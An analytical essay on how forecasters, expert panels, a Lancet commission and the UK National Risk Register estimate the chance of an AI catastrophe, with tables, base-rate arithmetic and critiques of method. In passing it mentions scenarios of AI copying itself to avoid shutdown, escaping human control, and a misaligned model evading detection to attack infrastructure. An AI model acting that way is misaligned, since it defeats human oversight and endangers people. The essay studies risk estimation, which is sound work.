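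For dates after 2030, the Institute used reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster gave her own probability, predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and was scored on how close those predictions were to their actual answers. The hope is that someone who understands other people's reasoning well enough to predict their answers will also think more carefully about her own. But a forecaster who disagreed with everyone else could still get a top score, so the method doesn't directly reward an accurate view of AI.

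The Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. That is about 800 million people today, or 800 times the Delphi study's threshold for deaths. It defined extinction as a population below 5,000. These events are much easier to recognise than "adverse outcomes".

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
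| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' medians come from only about 30 people. All the forecasts date from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 35 times the superforecasters' by 2030, but less than six times by 2100. To get a ten-year estimate, we can assume that the risk builds up evenly between 2030 and 2050. The experts' forecasts then imply about a 1.7% chance of catastrophe by 2036, and the superforecasters' imply about 0.2%. Both estimates are probably a little high, because both groups assigned much less risk per year before 2030 than after it, which suggests that they expected the yearly risk to grow.

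Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100, almost twice the chance they gave AI. But they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction, at 0.38% compared with 0.074% for nuclear weapons. The ranking of these two risks therefore depends on how many deaths the organisers set as the threshold.

The Institute also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the dangers. Both groups gave AI the largest share, so their disagreement apparently matters little for deciding which danger to fund next. Superforecasters put nuclear risk ahead of AI only when a final survey question asked them to divide $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these dangers.

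### Four months of argument

Much of the debate was about whether an AI could kill so many people even if that were its goal. Doubters pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, and argued that an AI would gain little from the effort of reaching them and that humans would defend themselves. The other side listed bioweapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains as possible methods, and argued that an AI might need to succeed only once. The teams also disagreed about whether companies would hand critical systems to AI for efficiency or hold back because of the danger.

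Different expectations about how fast AI would develop explain only part of the gap. After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can cheaply replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%.

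In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side changed the other's views much. They say this would be puzzling if people were weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for confirmation when they are unlikely to be proven wrong. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run.

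That pattern has an innocent explanation too. Someone who thought in 2022 that dangerous systems were 20 years away would have made ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. This doesn't as easily explain why the same people overestimated how worried everyone else was. Their error suggests that they hadn't understood the opposing view very well.

The reciprocal scores seem to favour the superforecasters, since the people who predicted others best were generally less worried. Among experts in the top fifth, the median for catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, compared with 12% for all the experts, but the 3% comes from only five people. Superforecasters also scored better because they were better at predicting one another, while both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts together.

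### Eight more weeks

The deadlock may also have persisted because participants hadn't engaged enough with the arguments about extinction. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many had barely encountered these arguments before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, was too short to absorb them. The Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why.

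In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe how 11 "sceptics" and 11 "concerned" participants spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The organisers found the concerned participants, all experts, through the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. The organisers chose the groups for their disagreement, so neither group's forecasts show what a typical expert or superforecaster thinks.

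Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but argument doesn't seem to have been the main reason. Three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention politicians and the public were paying to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that spring.

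The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, the median concerned participant spent 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so lack of effort is not a good explanation for their disagreement.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents' estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

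This is a small effect, but no crux could have a very large one. If *C* stands for a crux coming true, a consistent forecaster's present estimate has to satisfy

P(catastrophe) = P(*C*) × P(catastrophe if *C*) + P(not *C*) × P(catastrophe if not *C*)

Rosenberg and colleagues describe a sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of coming true. She would raise her forecast to 3.37% if it did and lower it to 0.41% if it didn't, which average to her current 1% when weighted by probability. They consider this question quite informative, yet neither answer would bring her close to a 20% forecast of catastrophe. If she expected the evidence to raise her forecast that far, her current forecast would already be higher.

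The two groups agreed more than their headline forecasts suggest. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The concerned group gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, that AI would lead to very bad outcomes within a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. Much of their disagreement was about timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, compared with 2450 for the sceptics. A survey about the next ten years therefore covers the period on which these people disagree most.

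The sceptics also started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* disagreed about how to interpret that last difference. One argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them, and that failing to persuade a group of proven forecasters is a bad sign. The reply is persuasive as a general rule, but it would also have been a reason not to expect any of the unprecedented events that did happen.

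Many sceptics didn't find their own estimates reassuring. One wrote that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. That seems right for precautions with few downsides, but it is less convincing for a long halt to AI development, which would deprive people of the benefits of AI and would be much easier to justify at 25% than at 0.12%.

### A factor of 600,000

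The Institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. When it asked them for percentages, their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, close to the AI experts' 3%.

In a follow-up, people from the same sample first saw ten known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their estimates by filling in the X in "1 in X". The median for extinction fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction caused by AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower than 2%.

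The lower answers aren't necessarily better. Superforecasters put extinction from natural causes alone, such as an asteroid, at 0.0043% by 2100, or about 1 in 23,000. It would be odd if the chance of extinction from all causes together were hundreds of times smaller. Most respondents probably had no definite probability in mind and based their answers on how the question was asked. A box for percentages suggests numbers from 1 to 99, while a list that includes lightning and presidents suggests odds of one in millions.

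The follow-up both changed the format and added the examples, so nobody can tell which mattered more. A better test would show some people the same examples as percentages (0.0003% for lightning) and give others odds with more ordinary examples, such as a die landing on 5.

Experts and superforecasters are probably harder to sway, because many experts already had a view and superforecasters regularly use probabilities. But the tournament didn't run this test on them, and a sixfold shift would be as large as the whole gap between the two groups on catastrophe by 2100. They may also have had cues of their own. The background notes to the extinction question mentioned the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 10%. One participant, who had put the risk at 22%, suspected that others treated Ord's figure as the upper limit of respectable opinion.

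### Who has been more accurate

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. These are the average probabilities each group gave to what actually happened.

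| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four events aren't independent, since the same general improvement in language models drove all of them. Treated as one surprise, they would favour the experts by a factor of between two and four. Multiplying the four ratios together gives a factor of about 65, but that would be valid only if the events were independent.

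On climate technology, superforecasters were more accurate than experts. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Experts were also less accurate on the price of green hydrogen. They seem to have expected more change than superforecasters in both fields, which helped their accuracy on AI but hurt it on climate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the existing trend.

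None of this is much evidence about catastrophe, because the more accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried about it than the rest. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave that a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

### Weighting experts by their record

Engineers and volcanologists have long had a way to favour the better judges on a panel. In the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, experts first answer "seed" questions whose true answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each one, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Her weight is then

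weight ∝ calibration score × information score

and it is zero if her calibration score falls below a cut-off. The information score rewards narrow ranges, so nobody can win by answering "between zero and a trillion".

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the panellist. Over 20 seed questions, about two of that expert's ranges should miss the true answer. Suppose one panellist misses four times and another misses eight times, and both err equally often on the high and low sides. Their scores are about 0.62 and 0.006. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first panellist gets about 100 times the weight of the second.

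This is sensible for a volcano, where the seed questions can be about earlier eruptions. For AI catastrophe, the answer would depend on which seed questions the organisers chose. Weighting the tournament's two medians equally gives 7.1% by 2100. Weighting each group by the average probability it gave to the four AI outcomes, a cruder method than Cooke's, gives 9.2%. Using climate questions instead would move the answer back towards 2.13%. Short-run accuracy wasn't correlated with any particular view of long-term risk, so weighting individuals by their whole record would probably give about the same result as weighting them equally.

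Choosing the right expert would also remove only some of the uncertainty. For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the Institute recruited 339 experts to make regular forecasts about AI. About half of the total variation in their forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### The 2026 panel

Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the same panel answered questions about catastrophe, again defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This time, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate medians for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

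| Experts' median for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Spreading the risk after 2030 evenly, as before, gives roughly 0.4% by 2036 under slow progress and 2.2% under rapid progress. The figure for the tournament's experts was 1.7%, inside that range. So there is no sign that experts have become much more worried about a disaster on this scale since 2022, although the panel and the question are different. The results also show that experts think much of the risk depends on how fast AI improves in the next few years, which both groups have misjudged before.

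The Institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. Superforecasters thought this slightly more likely than experts did, with a median of 70% against 62%, while the public said 35%. Superforecasters and experts both gave even odds that such an event, if it happened at all, would come by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly a third within ten years. Superforecasters evidently do think AI could cause harm, and in 2022 they differed from experts mainly over whether a disaster could grow from dozens of deaths to hundreds of millions.

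Wording has caused problems for this panel too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* presented a question about what panellists would later say as if it were about what would happen, and the Institute corrected the report after readers noticed. The two questions differ because someone who thinks rapid progress has a 30% chance, and that everyone will agree if it happens, expects either all of the panel or none of it to say so, rather than 30%.

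### Ten billion years of healthy life

The gap between the two groups matters a great deal to anyone comparing AI with other threats to health. On 11 October 2026, a commission of 35 experts and leaders set up by the medical journal *The Lancet* published estimates for 17 global threats. According to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*, the commission put the potential loss from malicious AI at about 10.4 billion years of healthy life by 2100, roughly the same as for obesity or natural pandemics. Common Dreams reports that this category includes AI systems that escape human control as well as people who use AI to build weapons.

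The estimate is presumably weighted by probability, because extinction would eliminate hundreds of billions of years of healthy life. The press coverage doesn't give those probabilities. CNN reports only that the forecasters who worked with the commission showed "wide divergence".

Replacing the superforecasters' 2.13% with the experts' 12% multiplies any expected loss by 5.6, as long as the harm stays the same. The commission's figure of 10.4 billion years would rise to 59 billion if it used 2.13% and switched to 12%, or fall to 1.8 billion if it used 12% and switched to 2.13%.

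The harm might not stay the same, because the groups disagree even more about extinction. Suppose each of today's 8 billion people has 40 healthy years left, and any catastrophe short of extinction kills exactly a tenth of them. Humanity would then lose 32 billion healthy years in such a catastrophe and 320 billion in an extinction.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a catastrophe short of extinction | 1.75% | 9% |
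| Chance of extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected loss from catastrophe (billion years) | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Expected loss from extinction (billion years) | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Total expected loss (billion years) | 1.8 | 12.5 |

The experts' total is seven times the superforecasters', and most of each total comes from extinction, the less likely outcome. The commission's 10.4 billion is between the two totals and closer to the experts'. This isn't evidence that the commission used the experts' probabilities, since it may have counted smaller attacks or people not yet born.

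AI would stay on the commission's list under either set of forecasts. According to CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, commission co-chair Christopher Murray had set out to cover threats that would each cause the loss of more than a billion life-years, and the lower estimate for AI, from the superforecasters, is 1.8 billion. But a health ministry that spent in proportion to expected harm would spend about a sixth as much on AI as on obesity if it used the superforecasters' forecasts, and slightly more on AI than on obesity if it used the experts'.

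## The UK National Risk Register: rating a described scenario

For the UK's National Risk Register, government officials describe a particular disaster, such as a pandemic that makes half the population ill, then estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. The tournament's forecasters, by contrast, knew how many deaths counted as a catastrophe, but each had to imagine how AI might cause them. The government hasn't published such estimates for an AI catastrophe, though its method could cover some of the ways one might happen.

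The register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The UK Government published the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), on 14 July. It contains 95 risks, according to *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026).

### From a scenario to a score

The department or agency responsible for a risk writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for it, the worst plausible version of the event, excluding highly unlikely variations. In internal guidance released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials explain that applying this standard to every risk stops them from comparing the best case of one with the worst case of another. They also ask for evidence behind each scenario, such as intelligence reports, accurate data or historical precedent. Officials who rate the register's pandemic therefore work from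 a description instead of having to imagine their own outbreak, as the World Economic Forum's respondents do.

The method chapter of the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2025) defines likelihood as the chance that the scenario happens at least once within a set period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for terrorism, cyberattacks and other malicious acts, which can change much faster. To estimate likelihood, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis for accidents and natural hazards. For malicious acts, they weigh the attackers' intent against their capability and the vulnerability of their targets.

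Departments then score the scenario's impact from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security and international relations. They combine these into one overall score. The government publishes some of the scoring bands, but no formula for combining the scores.

| Score | Likelihood | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
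| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Experts from industry, charities, universities and government review the results for inconsistent scores and point out where the evidence is uncertain. They challenge the department's estimate rather than supply their own, so there is no panel average and no published spread of answers like the one in the Delphi study. Each score still gets a confidence rating, which the register shows as lines extending from the risk's dot on the chart.

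The pandemic entry in the 2026 edition, for example, describes an unknown pathogen that gives symptoms to up to half the population, about 35 million people. The UK Government puts its likelihood at 5–25% over five years, which scores 4. Even one death for every 30,000 people who fell ill would mean nearly 1,200 deaths, enough to score 5 for deaths. COVID-19 killed more than 200,000 people in the UK. The overall impact score is 5, which puts the pandemic in the top row of the matrix, and its likelihood score puts it one column from the right. If the yearly risk stays constant, 5–25% over five years becomes roughly 10–44% over ten.

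This likelihood applies to the scenario, not to pandemics in general. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the same length of time. *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat* (Le Net, 2026) reports that the agency puts the chance of a pandemic from influenza or a new coronavirus above 25%. The two figures are compatible if the agency's figure includes milder outbreaks than the register's, which seems likely.

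### What wider bands repair

The register's scale gives a numerical range for each band of likelihood and deaths, and each band is about five times as high as the one below it. The ranges fix a serious fault of ordinary 1-to-5 ratings, which don't show what a 3 stands for. As with the Forum's 2007 bands, a reader can also estimate an expected loss. For example, a risk with a 1–5% chance of killing 201 to 1,000 people has an expected loss of about two to 50 deaths.

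The register's bands for deaths and money are also better matched than the Delphi study's thresholds for a catastrophe (a million deaths or $100 billion), which equate one death with $100,000. The register's top band starts just above 1,000 deaths or at about £10 billion, or about £10 million per death. In the lowest band the figure is nearer £1 million, because the money bands widen tenfold at each step and the bands for deaths only fivefold.

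The top impact band has no upper limit, however, which matters a great deal for AI. An accident that kills 1,001 people and a plague that kills everyone in Britain both score 5 for deaths. The two invented risks from the discussion of the Forum's old survey illustrate the problem. Risk A, a 0.1% chance of ten million deaths, scores 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact. Risk B, a 60% chance of 1,000 deaths, scores 5 and 4. Adding the scores, as Levine recommends for logarithmic scales, gives B 9 and A 6, although A's expected death toll is about 17 times larger.

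If the bands for deaths kept widening fivefold at each level, the scale would need 11 levels to include the death of the whole UK population.

The trade magazine Professional Security points out another odd result. In the 2025 register, a failure of the national electricity grid scored 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood, while a disaster in a British overseas territory scored 3 for impact and 5 for likelihood. The two risks tie whether the scores are multiplied (15) or added (8). The tie would be about right if the grid failure killed slightly more than 1,000 people, but not if it killed 20,000.

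The two time periods also distort the comparison. A cyberattack with a 5–25% chance over two years has a 12–51% chance over five, if the yearly rate is constant. The government plots it in the same column as a flood with a 5–25% chance over five years, so the matrix understates the likelihood of malicious acts relative to natural hazards.

### How the government treats AI

The register first discussed AI in 2023, according to Tech Monitor, but did not score it as a risk. None of the 89 risks in the 2025 edition was an AI catastrophe. In its guide to the 2026 edition, the government still calls AI a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The guide's list of additions includes digital failures, cyberattacks on water systems and interference in democracy, but no AI disaster.

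The UK Government analyses AI separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which covers 26 long-term risks. The AI entry covers biased decisions, job losses, fraud and disinformation, and links AI to cyberattacks and the design of bioweapons. It gives no likelihood or impact score and doesn't discuss systems that escape human control.

Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, asked in February 2026 whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, replied that the government already covered AI as a chronic risk, and that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had its own AI risk register, which included such scenarios (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). He gave no scores from that register.

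The UK Government keeps chronic risks separate for two main reasons. The register is for people who plan for emergencies, while slow problems call for changes in policy. The government also argues that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks makes the usual estimates of probability and impact less effective. These are good reasons not to score the effect of AI on jobs, which has no start date and no single outcome, but much weaker reasons not to score a sudden AI disaster, which would need an emergency response like any other. The government wrote in 2025 that advances in AI have implications "spanning chronic and acute risks".

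Lack of precedent can't be the whole explanation either. Britain has never had a total failure of its electricity grid, yet the 2025 register gave one a 1–5% chance over five years. But engineers know how the grid works and can study blackouts abroad, such as the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. There is nothing comparable to study for loss of control of AI.

AI can still affect the scores of other risks. Departments must now show how chronic risks, including AI, worsen sudden events. But a reader can't tell from a score how much AI contributed. If AI raised the chance of a large biological attack from 1.5% to 4%, the likelihood score would stay at 3. If it raised the chance from 4% to 6%, the score would rise to 4 without indicating that AI was the cause.

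The government can also defend the omission on the grounds that it plans for consequences that many disasters share, such as mass casualties or the loss of power, whatever the cause. A hospital can prepare for a pandemic without knowing whether an AI system helped to design the virus. This reasoning holds for hospitals, but it doesn't help officials decide how much to spend on prevention, where the cause matters. Planning for shared consequences also wouldn't prepare them to shut down an AI system that was copying itself between data centres.

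### Criticisms and changes

Critics have mostly objected to the short horizon, the reliance on one scenario per risk, and the handling of very rare events. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee criticised the two-year horizon that the government then used for all risks, and thought the process dealt poorly with unlikely but very harmful events. *Future Proof* (2021), a report by Toby Ord, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther for a British think tank, also called for a longer view and more attention to extreme risks.

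The government has since extended the period to five years for accidents and natural hazards. Professional Security welcomes this but calls the two-year period for malicious risks too short. The government kept two years because such threats change quickly. That is reasonable for deciding where to send police next year, but less helpful for AI safeguards that take longer than two years to build.

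The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method at the government's request in 2021 and recommended exploring a range of scenarios for each risk. COVID-19 had shown the need for this. Before 2023, the pandemic scenario was a disease like influenza. The 2017 register had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, with a scenario of up to 100 deaths. Planners who took the two entries literally would have prepared for a flu pandemic or a small outbreak of a new disease, but not for a pandemic of a new disease. In 2024, Heather Hallett, chair of the public inquiry into the pandemic, also recommended that the government stop relying on single scenarios.

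The government now adds scenarios when they would have very different effects or need different plans. It also updates risks when evidence changes instead of waiting for the next full review, and has brought in outside experts to examine the classified assessments. But only five numbered entries on the 2026 matrix have more than one scenario, and three of the 13 scenarios in those entries are different kinds of flood. The register describes variations on some of the other entries' scenarios but doesn't score them.

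The changes have helped least with very rare events. Officials still leave out highly unlikely variations before scoring, and they put everything left with a chance below 0.2% into one band, whether the chance is one in 600 or one in a billion. The government accepts that no assessment can identify every risk and relies on its general preparations for the rest. Leaving out the extremes is sensible for a county deciding how many sandbags to buy, because it could never afford to prepare for the worst flood imaginable, but experts concerned about AI worry mostly about the extreme outcomes.

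### Could AI have a score over ten years?

The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* uses the UK assessment as a benchmark for AI risk and puts the chance of losing control of an AI system at 10–20% over five years. That would score 4 for likelihood, the same as the pandemic. But "losing control" could mean that a test system runs for an hour on someone else's server or that nobody can ever switch a system off, so raters can't choose an impact score without a described scenario.

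Officials could write a scenario in which, by the end of 2036, a criminal group uses an AI model to disable hospital computers across Britain for three weeks, and more than 1,000 patients die as a result. Someone in 2037 could check most of this, although investigators might disagree about which deaths to count. For cyberattacks, departments already consider the attackers' intent and capability and the targets' vulnerability. Here they would ask how much AI adds to the attackers' capability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes step-by-step routes from hazard to harm for six AI risks, including biological weapons and sudden loss of control, which officials could use to write other scenarios.

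Officials could estimate the risk over ten years by rating each half separately. If they gave the hospital attack a 2% chance in the first five years, and a 6% chance in the next five if it hadn't already happened, the chance over ten years would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.94, or about 8%. This avoids assuming that the yearly risk is constant, though the second estimate would be much more of a guess than the first.

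A set of scenarios would still leave out a lot. The six risks in the 2025 study include gradual loss of control, in which people hand over decisions bit by bit, so there is no obvious date on which to start an emergency plan. The register also scores mainly domestic harm, so an AI disaster that killed millions abroad but few people in Britain could get a modest score.

Splitting a danger into scenarios can also make it look smaller. If officials described ten independent AI disasters, each with a 0.5% chance over the period, each would score 2 for likelihood. The chance of at least one would be about 5%, on the border between a 3 and a 4, but the matrix would show only the ten separate scores. It would also omit any disaster that nobody thought to describe.

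The hardest decision for officials would be which outcomes to exclude as too unlikely before scoring begins. They can consult centuries of records for floods, but for AI they would have forecasts that disagree. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 0.35% chance of AI causing a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030, a probability in the register's second-lowest band. Superforecasters gave it 0.01%, and an official who believed the superforecasters could reasonably leave such a disaster out of the scenario.

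## Events that have never happened: what experts can base a number on

The World Economic Forum's respondents, the Delphi panel, the tournament's forecasters and the officials behind the UK register all had no past AI catastrophes to count. Statisticians can estimate the chance of an event that has never happened, but for AI their methods give ten-year probabilities from well under 1% to more than 60%, depending on what the analyst assumes before looking at the evidence.

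### What a record of no catastrophes is worth

The best-known method is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the 1770s. Suppose an AI catastrophe has the same unknown chance, *θ*, of happening each year. Laplace's method starts by treating every value of *θ* from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, which statisticians call a uniform prior.

The chance of *n* years without a catastrophe is (1 − *θ*)^*n*. Its average over all values of *θ* is

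∫₀¹ (1 − *θ*)^*n* d*θ* = 1/(*n* + 1)

By the same calculation, the chance of *n* + *k* quiet years in a row is 1/(*n* + *k* + 1). Dividing this by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that *k* more quiet years will follow the *n* that have already passed:

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *k* + 1)

*From Hume to Jaynes* (2025) derives (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) as the chance that, after *n* years without a catastrophe, the next year will also pass without one. Under the same rule, after ten years without a catastrophe, the chance of ten more is 11/21, or 52%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is 48%.

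That answer depends heavily on when the count starts. *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI Timelines* notes that the field of AI is usually dated to a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth College. Counting from then gives 70 years without a catastrophe and a 12% chance of one in the next ten. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gives about four years and a 67% chance. The rule gives the same chance for a million deaths, the death of a tenth of humanity and human extinction, because none has happened.

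The choice of prior matters just as much. A prior recommended by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which puts more weight on values of *θ* near 0 and 1, lowers the 48% to about 29%. Tom Davidson rejects the uniform prior in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). He was estimating when someone would build artificial general intelligence, which also has no past cases. The uniform prior implies a 50% chance of success in the first year, which he considers implausibly high, so he picks a lower first-year chance and updates from there.

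A more drastic change is to allow that the event may be impossible. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) shows that the estimated chance of an exception is then roughly inversely proportional to the square of the number of trials without one. If an analyst starts with a 50% belief that AI can never cause a catastrophe, and otherwise a uniform prior over the yearly chance of one, ten years without a catastrophe raise that belief to 92%. The chance of a catastrophe in the next ten years is then 4%.

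| Assumption before looking at the record | After 10 quiet years | After 70 quiet years |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 48% | 12% |
| Jeffreys prior | 29% | 6% |
| 1% chance in the first year | 8% | 6% |
| 50% belief that it can never happen | 4% | 0.2% |

In the third row, which follows Davidson's method, the start date hardly matters because the result depends mostly on the 1% chance assumed for the first year. The analyst has replaced an arbitrary start date with a judgement they still have to defend.

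Confidence intervals don't require priors, but they rule out very little here. An analyst can reject any yearly chance that would have made the record of no events less than 5% likely. This leaves an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* after *n* years without an event, which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) calls the rule of three. Seventy years without an event therefore rule out a chance above about 4% a year, or 35% over ten years. Ten years without one rule out only a ten-year chance above 95%, because an event with a 95% chance of happening each decade would still be absent from about one decade in 20.

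All of these methods assume that past years resemble future ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows how this can go wrong. Laplace's rule of succession gives a ten-year-old child a 1-in-12 chance of dying within a year and an 80-year-old man a 1-in-82 chance, because he has survived more years. AI has a similar problem. No AI system in 1970 could have killed a million people, even if its designers had wanted it to, so the lack of such a catastrophe that year is not evidence that later systems are safe. A reader of *Grokking Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* made a similar objection, that AI has no clear "first trial", and called the method useless.

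That seems too harsh, since the calculations do show that such a short record without a catastrophe is compatible with almost any view of AI risk, so neither side can use it to dismiss the other.

### Looking for something comparable

Davidson suggests choosing the first-year chance using common sense and a reference class, the set of past cases used to calculate a base rate. People who estimate AI risk have compared it with new technologies, industrial disasters, pandemics and the extinction of species. Simple counts for these reference classes give very different estimates.

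| Reference class | Record | Implied chance over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemics | About five since 1918 have killed more than a million people | 37% |
| Industrial disasters | None in 150 years has killed a million people | 6%, by Laplace's rule |
| Major technologies | None of about two dozen has killed a tenth of humanity within five years | 4% for the next technology, by Laplace's rule (no time limit) |
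| Mammal species | A typical species lasts about a million years | 0.001% |

The estimate depends on the death threshold as well as the reference class. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, so a threshold of one million would make the car a technology that causes a catastrophe every year. If the threshold were a tenth of humanity, no pandemic since 1918 would count, but the Black Death might. One such event in about 700 years suggests a chance of 1.4% per decade.

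Narrowing the reference class can change the estimate even more. Extinction looks very unlikely when judged from mammals in general, but more likely than not when judged from large mammals that met humans, which is where the worried side in the 2023 adversarial collaboration started. Most kinds of large mammal in Australia and the Americas disappeared after people arrived, though a changing climate may have contributed and the extinctions took thousands of years.

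There is a good argument that none of these classes fits. Steam engines don't make plans, chemical leaks don't copy themselves to other continents, and viruses can't predict what their victims will do. The mammals faced a rival they hadn't built and couldn't regulate. AI systems are also changing so quickly that those of 2030 may have little in common with those of 2020, and even less with older technologies such as the steam engine.

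The usual reply is that ignoring every reference class is worse. A forecaster who refuses all comparisons will probably still use one without noticing, perhaps a film or the last disaster in the news. If she starts from the 4% for major technologies and ends at 20%, she has to explain why AI is five times as dangerous as a typical major technology, and others can dispute her reasons. A forecaster who ends at 0.01% has just as much to explain. This is a good reason to look at several classes, but not to treat any of their base rates as the answer.

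Davidson adjusts his inputs whenever the results look unreasonable. This is sensible, but it means his conclusion partly reflects his own judgement of which results are reasonable.

Some AI risks have better precedents than others. Saeri and colleagues note that experts can base estimates of AI-enabled cybercrime partly on past cybercrime. The experts they surveyed disagreed more about misaligned AI, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation, which have no historical base rates.

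### What experts use instead

The comments that Saeri and colleagues published suggest that experts rely heavily on causal stories, recent events and one another.

Two experts gave different numbers because they used different causal models. One extended current trends to predict that AI models in 2030 will complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. This expert reasoned that a misaligned model with this ability could go undetected and attack critical infrastructure, and so judged catastrophe "quite likely" without new safeguards. The other expected many narrow AI agents instead of one superintelligence, and so gave more weight to moderate harm and less to the extremes.

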